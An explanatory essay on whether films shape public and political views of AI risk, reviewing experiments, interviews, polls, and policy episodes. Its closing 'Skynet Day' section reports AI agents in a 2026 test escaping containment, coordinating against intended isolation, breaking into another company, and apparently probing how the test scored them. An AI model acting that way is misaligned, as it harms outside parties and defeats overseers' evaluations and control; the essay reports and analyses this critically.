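But the study had no control group, so the arguments may not have caused all of the rise. After an hour with the speaker, people may have felt it was polite to agree with him, even on an anonymous form. About 180 people attended, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with a very alarming title. Their estimates were already far above those of AI researchers, who gave a median of 5 per cent when a 2023 survey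 asked them a similar question without the assumption about restraint. The speaker also wrote the study with one co-author and had a book to promote.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, an hour of direct argument from a leading advocate moved an interested audience by about 6 points on average, and most of them did not change their views. A film that never states its argument, and that viewers know is fiction, might have less effect. But films reach people who would never go to such a talk, and the Harvard results suggest that newcomers are the easiest to persuade.

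### A decisive experiment

A convincing test of an AI film would need many more people than most of these experiments had. The number depends on how much people's answers vary and how small an effect is worth finding. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the true difference between the groups. Suppose that people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess. The formula then gives 9,800 / δ². If a film raised estimates by 6 points, about 270 people in each group would be enough. If it raised them by 2 points, each group would need 2,450.

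The choice of film matters as much as the numbers. Showing *The Terminator* to people who have known its plot since childhood would measure the effect of a reminder, much like Young and Carpenter's priming. A new or obscure film would be better, such as the television version of "Autofac", which few people have seen. Researchers could compare it with an equally obscure story about a machine uprising to find out whether people learn to fear the particular failure they watched or become more nervous about AI in general.

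The control group should watch an unrelated film that is equally gripping. Another group could read or hear the case for AI risk without a story, which would show whether fiction has any effect beyond that of the argument. Researchers would also have to disguise the study's purpose, for example by asking about AI among a dozen other risks, because people who have just watched a film about evil robots can easily guess why they are being asked about robots.

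A laboratory experiment would be artificial, because most people don't watch films because a researcher told them to. A more natural method is to offer free cinema tickets to a random half of a large sample when a new AI film comes out, then question everyone some weeks later. The researchers would compare everyone who was offered tickets with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they saw the film, so it wouldn't matter that keener people were more likely to use the tickets.

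This method needs larger groups than a laboratory experiment. If 60 per cent of people offered a free ticket saw the film and 10 per cent of the others saw it anyway, the offer would have raised attendance by 50 percentage points. A film that raised its viewers' estimates by 6 points would then produce a difference of only 3 points between the groups. Each group would need about 1,100 people, four times as many as in the laboratory.

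Neither design could measure the effect of growing up with these stories, and researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up without them. The nearest substitute might be to follow a large group of children from before they see their first film about a dangerous machine, and check whether their ideas about AI change soon afterwards. This would have some of the same problems as the surveys, because parents who let a nine-year-old watch *The Terminator* probably differ from other parents in many ways, but it would at least include people who had not yet encountered the stories.

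## What people can picture and what they worry about

The surveys of science fiction viewers mostly asked what people expect, fear or support, not what they can picture. Vicsek and Pinter, of Corvinus University of Budapest, asked about both.

### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were aged 19 to 23 and went to universities in Budapest. Vicsek and Pinter wanted people without expert knowledge, so they left out anyone who studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics or who worked in IT. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

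Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to describe a good and a bad long-term future involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen. A student could therefore describe a robot war without predicting one.

The students found it easy to imagine bad futures. Many thought of *The Terminator* first, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. One described everything in flames and people running from robots in a kind of civil war, then added that he had probably got this from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario, including one who just said "Like the Matrix!" when the interviewer asked her for a very negative future.

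Students found good futures much harder to picture. They hoped AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but usually described these hopes only briefly. Many pictured machines that cooked, cleaned and switched the lights on, and one based his on the robot vacuum cleaner. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful science fiction (*Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*). None of these is a utopia, but students sometimes borrowed the pleasant part of a film, before the trouble starts.

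People find bad AI futures much easier to describe than good ones, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the imagination gap. More than half of the students said so themselves. Fewer said the good future was easier, but some of them explained that they were trying to stay optimistic, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect some wishful thinking.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. Vicsek and Pinter take those seven as a sign that people who feel unaffected by science fiction still draw on it. But 43 of the other 52 students also brought it up, which is 83 per cent, compared with 88 per cent of the eight. If people mention films equally often whether or not they feel influenced, the mentions may only show that everybody knows the films and expects the interviewer to know them too. Eight people are too few to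 decide between these explanations.

Science fiction could influence even students who hadn't watched it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another never watched science fiction but knew about machine takeovers from friends and internet jokes.

The students expected much milder futures than the ones they described. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Nearly everyone else thought films exaggerate something real. Students typically placed the very bad outcomes 100 to 200 years away but thought helpful household machines were achievable. Vicsek and Pinter worry about this long timeline, because research on psychological distance suggests that people do less about dangers that seem far off.

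A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they reacted against them and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The interviews can't show how common this reaction is, but it could hide the films' influence in the surveys of science fiction viewers. If films frighten some viewers and make others more sympathetic to AI, the average opinion may hardly change even though the films affected many people.

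### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, many students had never used anything more advanced than a phone assistant such as Siri, which they didn't count as real AI. They often relied mainly on science fiction to picture AI's future. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Early students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for a long time, if ever, while some later students worried that it was already encroaching on artists' work.

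Using a chatbot led students to opposite conclusions about the films. Some thought the films were less far-fetched than they had seemed, because a program could already hold a fluent conversation. Others thought the experience showed how much the films exaggerate. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that personal experience made students rely less on science fiction overall. This is plausible, but they interviewed different students in each round, and the news about AI had changed between rounds.

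Vicsek and Pinter say that sixty students from one city can't represent the public, and that young, educated people may be less afraid of AI than others.

Bad futures may be easier to describe because a single failure can cause a disaster, while a good future depends on many things going well, rather than because of the films. People might find a wonderful future for farming or medicine just as hard to describe. The interviewers didn't ask about other subjects, so nobody knows whether the gap is specific to AI.

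Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They say that without detailed hopes to debate, people can only react to harms. They also warn that attractive visions can serve the interests of technology firms. The interviews support the claim that students struggle to describe good futures, but don't show that this changes how anyone votes or what anyone campaigns for.

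### What the word "AI" brings to mind

People mention films much less often when they aren't asked about a disaster. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots* (2019), and 622 of them explained how they would describe AI to a friend. About 42 per cent gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator*, and six named Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title was in the question.

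That is about 2 per cent of the answers, against 83 per cent of the students in Budapest. The questions probably explain most of the difference. People can describe AI to a friend with a simple definition, but the students had to describe the worst possible future, which requires a plot, and they could take one from a film.

Cave and colleagues then showed people eight statements about what AI might do, based on Cave and Dihal's four pairs of hopes and fears. People rated each one on ten-point scales. The table counts only those who chose one of the three points nearest to "concerned" or "likely".

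| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Replace the need for people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
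| Cater to people so well that they prefer it to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

More people were concerned about AI replacing them than about computers becoming more powerful than them. But the statement about replacement doesn't measure worry about jobs alone, because it also covered relationships and socialising, which Cave and colleagues admit was an oversight.

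In Cave and Dihal's scheme, the statement about powerful computers represents the fear of an uprising, but it doesn't mention a revolt or anyone getting hurt. Someone could agree with it after losing to a chess program, so it would be wrong to conclude that 30 per cent of the British public expected machines to rise up against people.

Worry about AI varies between countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Asked where they had learned about AI, 40 per cent named films or television shows, slightly fewer than named social media or television reports, and 13 per cent named their own experience of products. When people described their feelings about AI in their own words, about three in ten in Australia, Canada, France and the United States expressed worry, compared with 14 per cent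 in South Korea, 11 per cent in Nigeria and 9 per cent in India.

These figures need some care because the online samples in India and Nigeria were not nationally representative, and Indian panelists have a reputation for giving answers they think will please. The researchers also classed mentions of Skynet and the Terminator as "futuristic", so someone who wrote only "Skynet" would not have counted as worried.

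A more recent British survey suggests that people still associate AI with worse things than they expect from it. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports on an online survey of 4,947 adults that summer. Respondents associated AI mainly with negative ideas. But about four in ten expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with three in ten who expected a negative one, and 52 per cent expected it to improve healthcare. Their main worries were misinformation and jobs. Six in ten had used a chatbot in the previous three months, so most could draw on their own experience of AI as well as on films.

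### Fears in the polls of 2026

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI, in large part because of jobs. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults by Quinnipiac University. Seventy per cent thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. Fifty-five per cent thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points, and nearly two-thirds thought it would make education worse.

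In September, several current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The research firm Public First then polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of it and 26 per cent a moderate risk. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause AI development, and 31 per cent wanted to continue it.

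Later that week, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use them to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, since most thought the United States had to compete with China and many hoped for medical discoveries. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

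In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people worried much more about others using AI to do harm. In early October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which eight in ten respondents wanted AI to stay under human control. Republicans and Democrats both worried about jobs, and few people trusted either party to manage AI.

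### How much depends on the question

Pollsters can report very different levels of fear about human extinction, depending on what they ask and which answers they add together. The oldest figure here comes from a British Science Association survey described in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016).

| Country and year | What people agreed with | Share |
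|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | AI poses a threat to humanity's long-term survival | 36% |
| United States, 2026 | There is at least a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% |
| United States, 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| United States, 2026 | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

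The figures of 17, 37 and 63 per cent all come from Politico's poll. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is accurate, but the majority depends on counting people who called the risk moderate. The rows for 2016 and 2026 cannot be read as a trend because both the countries and the questions differed.

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction. She could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, since 5 per cent is a frightening chance of everyone dying. She might tell Politico that the risk is moderate, or even significant. If a pollster asked whether extinction was likely, she would say no. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave the same estimate, so the 73 per cent of the public who said they were "concerned" in one poll could broadly agree with the experts.

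The time limit also affects how people answer. Many of the Budapest students would have said no to a disaster within ten years and yes to one within 200. If a pollster leaves out the date, the results mix answers about the near future with answers about the distant future.

### What experts expect

Comparing experts with the public works better when both answer the same questions. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

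The experts thought the scenarios were more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging a scenario overall. This doesn't fit well with the idea that films frighten the public by making AI seem more capable than it is, because on average the public had lower expectations of AI than the experts but still viewed it less favorably.

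The two groups had similar views on some subjects, including medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but differed widely on whether AI should decide legal cases or make political decisions. Neither side is clearly mistaken about those decisions, because whether a machine should sentence people is partly a question of values, which knowing how the machine works doesn't answer. The experts may also see more benefit in AI because they chose to work on it or stand to gain from it.

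People who know more about AI are not always less afraid of it. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. They also cite research in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. Perceived risk and trust are different measures, and a person can know a technology well enough to use it confidently and still worry about what it will do to society.

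### Does the public expect a Terminator?

People probably don't expect a war with an army of robots in the next few decades. The Budapest students could easily describe such a war, but hardly any of them expected it. In the two American polls that compared the fears, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting by itself, as the machines do in *The Terminator*.

On the other hand, the fear of a rogue AI is common, though commentators often treat it as a fantasy from films. Most people in the CBS News survey worried about models acting on their own, and 17 per cent of Politico's sample thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The pollsters didn't ask how people thought this would happen. Someone who expects it could be picturing killer robots, an engineered disease or humanity's slow loss of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues describe.

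Experts' public statements could also explain the answers without any help from films. Brauner and colleagues cite an argument by Neri and Cozman that such statements make people more aware of existential risk from AI, and Politico's pollsters started work when these statements were in the headlines. Films may still supply the picture that people attach to a warning from the news. A pollster could easily check this by asking everyone who sees a risk of extinction to describe, in a sentence or two, what would happen. If films supply the picture, many of the descriptions should mention robots.

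### Whether dramatic risks crowd out present harms

Critics of talk about AI catastrophe often say that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public risk assessment, quotes the editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a similar but more careful view from Britain's House of Lords, which held that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The same article adds that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can draw attention away from harms in poorer ones, such as misinformation in Kenya.

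Some people who make this claim blame stories directly. Experts Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought popular culture distracts the public from what AI can currently do. One said that thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2025), whose work Vicsek and Pinter build on, classify AI narratives as "strong" or "weak" by the kind of AI they describe. Strong narratives are about superintelligence and conflict between humans and machines. Weak narratives are about existing systems, such as a biased program that screens job applicants, and their effects on people. Bory and his colleagues argue that strong narratives circulate so widely that they may draw attention and money away from the problems in weak ones.

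Vicsek and Pinter found the same split in their interviews. The students' bad futures were mostly strong narratives about uprisings and collapsing civilisations, while their good futures were weak narratives about smart homes. But the interviewers had asked about the long term, and someone asked to imagine the worst possible future is unlikely to mention a biased recruitment program. The answers show which disasters came to mind, but they don't show that these disasters kept the students from thinking about other dangers.

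Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

Participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

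The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. If such headlines also distract people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about existential risk | Adjusted p-value |
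|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

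A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed by luck if there is no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if none were true, we would expect three or four to pass that test by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values to make passing harder.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missed statistical significance and is the study's best evidence for distraction. It didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one from each category. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

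Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read, but rated the two as about equally significant if they happened. Taken literally, this would mean they thought a catastrophe for all of humanity mattered about as much as biased software. They may instead have been expressing how seriously they took each danger in general, which would make the ratings of impact, including the fall of 0.42, hard to interpret.

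The experiments used five headlines, so they didn't test the effect of a film, let alone thirty years of films, and people who read about existential risk in a survey have usually heard of it before. The control group read nothing, so the experiments also didn't test what happens when headlines about extinction replace headlines about other things, as they would on a newspaper's front page. In Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

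A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about her job, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend the same morning on job losses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI as human, makes this distinction between individuals and institutions. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook harms that researchers have already documented.

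*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. It finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has spread, and in some cases has grown. That is good evidence against the crudest version of the claim, but attention to immediate harms could have grown despite some crowding out. Suppose a parliament holds 10 hearings on AI one year and 30 the next, and the number about present harms rises from 4 to 10. Hearings on present harms have more than doubled, but their share has fallen from 40 to 33 per cent. Both sides could cite these figures, but the figures wouldn't show how many hearings present harms would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

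## Film references in politics and the news

Journalists have more than once credited films with changing government policy. A survey of a thousand people would not detect a film's effect on one person, even if that person was the president of the United States. But claims about policy are easier to check than claims about the public, because officials leave dates, memos and drafts behind. If officials were already working on a problem before the film came out, the film can only have sped up their work.

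### *WarGames* and the first computer security directive

*WarGames* (1983) is the best candidate for a film that changed policy. A teenager looking for new computer games accidentally dials into a military computer that generals have put in charge of America's missiles, and he starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps trying to win after he stops playing. It isn't hostile to anyone, which makes it more like Dick's autofac than like Skynet.

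Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and documents from Reagan's presidential library to reconstruct what happened next. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with the Soviet Union, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom tried not to smile. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months after his question Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive that set the first national policy on computer security.

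Vessey could answer within a week because a few officials had worried about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, had written that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer and take secret files. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's. He had also been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which was breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems and could expect those countries to try the same against American ones.

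Ware had helped the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who went to see him because they worried that their plot was implausible. He told them that some officers left a way into the system open so they could work from home at weekends. By the time the film alarmed Reagan, Ware's own warning had gone largely unheeded for 16 years.

According to Kaplan, the film prompted Reagan's question, which led to the studies. The government might still have produced a directive without the film, because real break-ins would probably have forced it to address computer security eventually. That same summer, newspapers reported that the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

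The film also had little to do with the most contentious part of the directive, which put the NSA in charge of protecting all the country's computers, including private ones. Nobody could get that idea from *WarGames*. Reagan's question went to people who already had views about who should run computer security, and they wrote the policy, with Latham as the main author. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, didn't want a spy agency in charge of computer security, and Congress passed a law he sponsored to override the directive.

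NSDD-145 addressed only the break-in in *WarGames*. Reagan was more troubled by the idea that a machine could start a war by mistake, according to Mark Weinberg, an aide who watched hundreds of films with him. Writing in The Washington Times (2018), Weinberg called *WarGames* the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking as president, but said it reinforced a fear of accidental nuclear war that Reagan already had. Reagan had announced his missile defence plan three months before he saw the film. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents the film as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. That is fair for computer security, where Reagan seems to have learned something new, but not for nuclear weapons, where the film confirmed what he already believed.

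### The campaign against killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, has often been accused of taking its fears from Hollywood. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended the campaign's main events. She found that fiction had not driven the activists, though it made it easier for rival groups of policy experts to talk to one another.

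Carpenter had set out much of the history in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Scientists and philosophers were the first to raise the alarm. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, said in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. In 2009 he and others founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose mission statement contains no science fiction. Established disarmament groups turned down the committee's request for help because they feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood fears. The groups didn't launch a campaign until 2013.

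On this evidence, the *Terminator* films delayed the campaign that critics say they inspired. Journalists had been using *Terminator* to write about military robots since at least 2007, and experienced campaigners were reluctant to take up the issue. When they finally did, they used the critics' phrase "killer robots" in their campaign's name. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, thought it best to mention science fiction once and then talk about the real world.

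Carpenter attended the United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, where delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons. Only speakers opposed to the campaigners mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor. Nils Melzer, a legal expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Among officials, campaigners talked about "meaningful human control" and whether a machine could obey the laws of war.

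The campaigners' publications referred to films somewhat more than Carpenter suggested. In 2014 Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, wrote an article for its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and another for Human Rights Watch called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". She was using films to get attention for a case she already believed in. Carpenter also relied partly on campaigners' accounts of their own motives, and they had an obvious reason to deny critics' accusations that they were copying Hollywood. But the disarmament groups' refusal to help in the early years is hard to explain if films had inspired them.

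Carpenter wrote in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post from when she was working on the subject, that jokes about science fiction can ease tension in an argument and remind people who disagree about serious matters that they are all nerds. A military lawyer and a disarmament activist may have very little in common except *Battlestar Galactica*, but a shared joke can help them start talking. This is a real effect on politics, but it is different from persuading people to support a ban.

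Reynolds (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites work in which science fiction directly influenced politics, partly by supplying stories to groups that want to ban killer robots. Carpenter's research fits that description only if "influence" includes helping people present views they already hold. It also matters whether the presentation works. In Young and Carpenter's survey, calling the weapons "killer robots" did not significantly change support for them.

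### Biden and the Entity

Forty years after Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* there. The villain is the Entity, a self-aware rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported the film night in *Biden signing new AI order* for the Associated Press (AP). Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

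Biden had already been working on AI for some time. In June, the month before the film came out, he met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss it and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers and his cabinet each held two meetings about AI. Reed said Biden was impressed and alarmed by fake images of himself and his dog, and by software that could copy someone's voice from three seconds of speech.

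The order reflects those worries much more than it reflects the film. Biden prioritised labelling AI-generated material because of the fake images and voices, and he wanted to protect older people from scammers who could sound like a relative. Other parts dealt with privacy, civil rights and workers. The part closest to the Entity required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, but it followed promises that AI companies had already made to the White House. Reagan asked a question and ordered a study after seeing *WarGames*, but in AP's account Biden did neither after the film.

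The story grew as other people repeated it. Two days after the order, Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign, a stronger claim than Reed had made. The American Family Association (2023), a conservative Christian group, then ran a piece about Biden's AI policy being based on a movie. In it, a commentator named Denton complained that most leaders get their idea of AI from science fiction and chase "the shiny object" instead of the real threat. He used the anecdote as evidence that films mislead governments, but Biden's policy dealt with voice-cloning scams and safety-test reports, which are practical concerns with little connection to the film.

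Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Officials had given agencies between 90 days and a year to complete most of its tasks, so those deadlines had already passed.

### A Terminator in every article

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large dangers, has had trouble with film images in its press coverage since it began. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its programme on futures, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She was speaking from memory, but others noticed the same habit. For the 2014 meeting in Geneva, the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters ran a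 similar headline with a picture from *The Terminator*. Editors usually choose the headlines and pictures, and Carpenter knew authors who were dismayed to see their arguments presented this way.

Far more people probably see these pictures than read the articles, since many readers only glance at the page. A Terminator above an article about AI risk also pairs a film villain with frightening text, the combination that went with the lowest support for AI in Bingaman's experiment. But the picture can also make the article easier to laugh at, which is how Melzer used it in Geneva.

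The institute has made frightening fiction of its own, the short film *Slaughterbots*, but it also pays for hopeful stories. It helped set up a competition for television scripts in which AI does some good. Even so, the winning entry is built around a murder, the first in a generation, which shakes the residents of a town where AI serves everyone equally.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, criticized such imagery more generally in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report from a project in which Cave and Dihal took part. The report describes popular portrayals of AI as exaggerating both hopes and fears, and as focusing too much on humanoid robots. It argues that this could misinform public debate and so affect research, funding and regulation. A government that pictures AI as a walking robot might regulate robots and neglect the software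 that decides who gets a loan.

That is plausible, and the paper presented it as a possibility, but the cases so far don't support it very well. Reagan's officials wrote a policy about hackers, which was the realistic part of *WarGames*, and Biden's order was mostly about things that aren't in *Mission: Impossible*. In both cases, the president watched the film, but specialists shaped the final text. The danger may be greater where a single politician drafts a bill quickly, or where pictures affect which problems get considered at all, though evidence of that second effect would be very hard to find.

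Politicians also use film references simply because everyone understands them. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". No policy followed from the image. In 2016 Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the American military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", meaning the problem of weapons that could decide whom to kill before people had agreed on the rules. The Pentagon had already issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, so Selva was giving a memorable name to a problem that his colleagues had written rules about.

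### Skynet Day

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) could attack and defend computer systems. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code and models. On 21 July, OpenAI announced the break-in. People on social media began calling the next day, 22 July, "Skynet Day".

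WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an AP article, shows how a journalist can make a comparison to a film and then qualify it. The writer opens by remarking that James Cameron did warn us and that Skynet now looks more like a forecast, but later concedes that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand" and that Cameron probably wasn't trying to warn anybody. According to legend, he got the idea from a fever dream. The full article gives a reasonable picture of what had happened, but someone who read only the headline would mostly remember Skynet.

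METR, a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them rather than to steal the answers.

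| | Skynet in *Terminator 2* | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What attacked | One military computer system | About 700 agents working together |
| Apparent aim | To avoid being switched off | To understand how the test scored them |
| When the makers noticed | The same night | A week after the attack ended |
| Outcome | Nuclear war and three billion deaths | A break-in at another company |

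People had reason to think of Skynet. The agents coordinated, and they did something OpenAI didn't want, outside the place where it thought it had confined them. That made them rogue AI in the ordinary sense. But they were investigating a score, which is a proxy objective, and their apparent aim makes them more like a factory scored on its deliveries than a machine fighting for its life.

That is worrying because an agent that understands the scoring can get high marks without doing what the test was supposed to measure, so its makers learn less from the test. This concern has nothing to do with Judgment Day. Christiano had a similar worry about tests for good behaviour. METR's conclusion is rightly tentative, because the reasons an agent writes down may not fully explain why it acted.

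In *【海外】「スカイネット」想起させるAI暴走で課題突き付ける欧米メディア*, the Japanese newspaper columnist Honda (本田) made the comparison with Skynet more carefully than most. He wrote that Skynet becomes self-aware and sees humanity as its enemy, while the AI in this case had neither will nor enmity and chose a method people hadn't anticipated. No one can be that certain about the agents' inner lives, but he was right to look at the choice of method. He thought the realistic danger was autonomous AI that keeps operating online and attacks power grids, banks or military networks.

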